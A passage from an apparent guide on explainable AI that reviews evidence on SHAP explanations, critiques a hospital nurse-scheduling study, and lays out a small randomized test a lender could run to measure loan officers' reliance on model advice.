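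*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) also reports better decisions on individual cases, and Marusich and colleagues cite another paper with this result, about picking mushrooms at an art festival. So the small average effect in Haag's analysis shouldn't discourage a lender with a specific reason to expect a benefit. The officer in the earlier example, who knew that a recorded default was a mistake, could use a SHAP chart to see that the model had counted it. An officer with only the information the model already has is less likely to benefit.

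### Evidence from the workplace

*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of explanations in a Taiwanese hospital. Managers in eight departments drew up schedules by hand for the first half of 2023, then used a new system for the second half. A random forest predicted how much work each nurse could take on, and another program used the predictions to assign shifts. Nurses could view SHAP explanations, and 82 of the 156 nurses did so at least once per scheduling cycle.

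Monthly scheduling time fell from 32 hours to 6, and nurses' average satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. Nurses who used the explanations more tended to be more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.46. Shia and colleagues treat this as evidence that explanations build trust.

The study can't show that the explanations made nurses happier, because the hospital introduced them together with the scheduling system. Nurses may have been happier because their shifts were fairer, and they might have been just as happy without SHAP. Nurses who already liked the system may also have been more willing to explore it. Without a comparison group, even the effect of the whole system is uncertain, although a fall from 32 hours to 6 is too large to attribute to the season. The hospital could have tested the explanations separately by giving everyone the system but showing SHAP explanations to a randomly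 chosen half of the nurses.

The figure of 82 nurses still shows that about half the staff will open an explanation when it concerns their own working hours, but it doesn't show whether they understood it or acted on it. The SHAP values also explained only the workload predictions, so a nurse who wanted to know why she had to work on Saturday night couldn't get a full answer from them.

Ratings from a small panel are even weaker evidence. If 9 of 12 randomly chosen specialists call an explanation helpful, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all specialists who would agree runs from about 47% to 91%. Researchers usually don't choose the panel at random, and Suh and colleagues found that many papers omit whether the participants had any connection with the authors. The panel's approval can't show that an explanation improves decisions, although a dozen specialists can be enough to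 reveal that it is confusing.

### A small test for a lender

A lender with 20 loan officers could run a useful test in a few days:

1. Choose 60 past loans with known outcomes that the model wasn't trained on. Include 40 that the model predicted correctly and 20 that it got wrong.
2. Show each officer 30 of the loans with the prediction alone and 30 with the prediction and the explanation. Assign the loans at random, keeping the same mix of correct and wrong predictions in both halves, and let half the officers start with each version.
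3. For each loan, record the officer's own decision, then show the model's advice and record the final decision.
4. Compare how often officers follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice, with and without the explanation.
5. Calculate overall accuracy from these rates, using the model's normal error rate instead of the one-in-three rate in the test.

The lender should decide before the test what improvement would justify using the explanation. At two minutes per loan, the officers would need 40 hours in total, which would cost €1,600 at €40 an hour.

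The test would produce 600 decisions per version, 200 of them with wrong advice. The margin of error for the change in overreliance would be roughly 10 percentage points, and wider if officers differ a lot in how they respond. The test could detect a serious increase in overreliance, but not an improvement as small as Haag's average.

Officers may also apply what they learned from the explanations to later loans without them, which would hide some of the benefit. Haag excluded studies with this design for that reason. But with only 20 officers, two separate groups of ten would give a much less precise result. The lender can check for this problem by comparing officers who had explanations first with those who had them second.

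The 60 loans can't represent all applicants, because the lender knows outcomes only for the loans it granted. It can partly make up for this by adding a few applications with deliberate errors, such as a recorded default that the attached documents show to be a mistake. If officers correct these errors more often with the explanation than without it, the explanation is helping them do something the model can't do alone.

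In a third version of the test, the lender could show each officer an explanation that belongs to a different applicant. If officers follow the model just as often with the wrong explanation as with the right one, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. The lender should use this version only on old cases and tell the officers about it afterwards.
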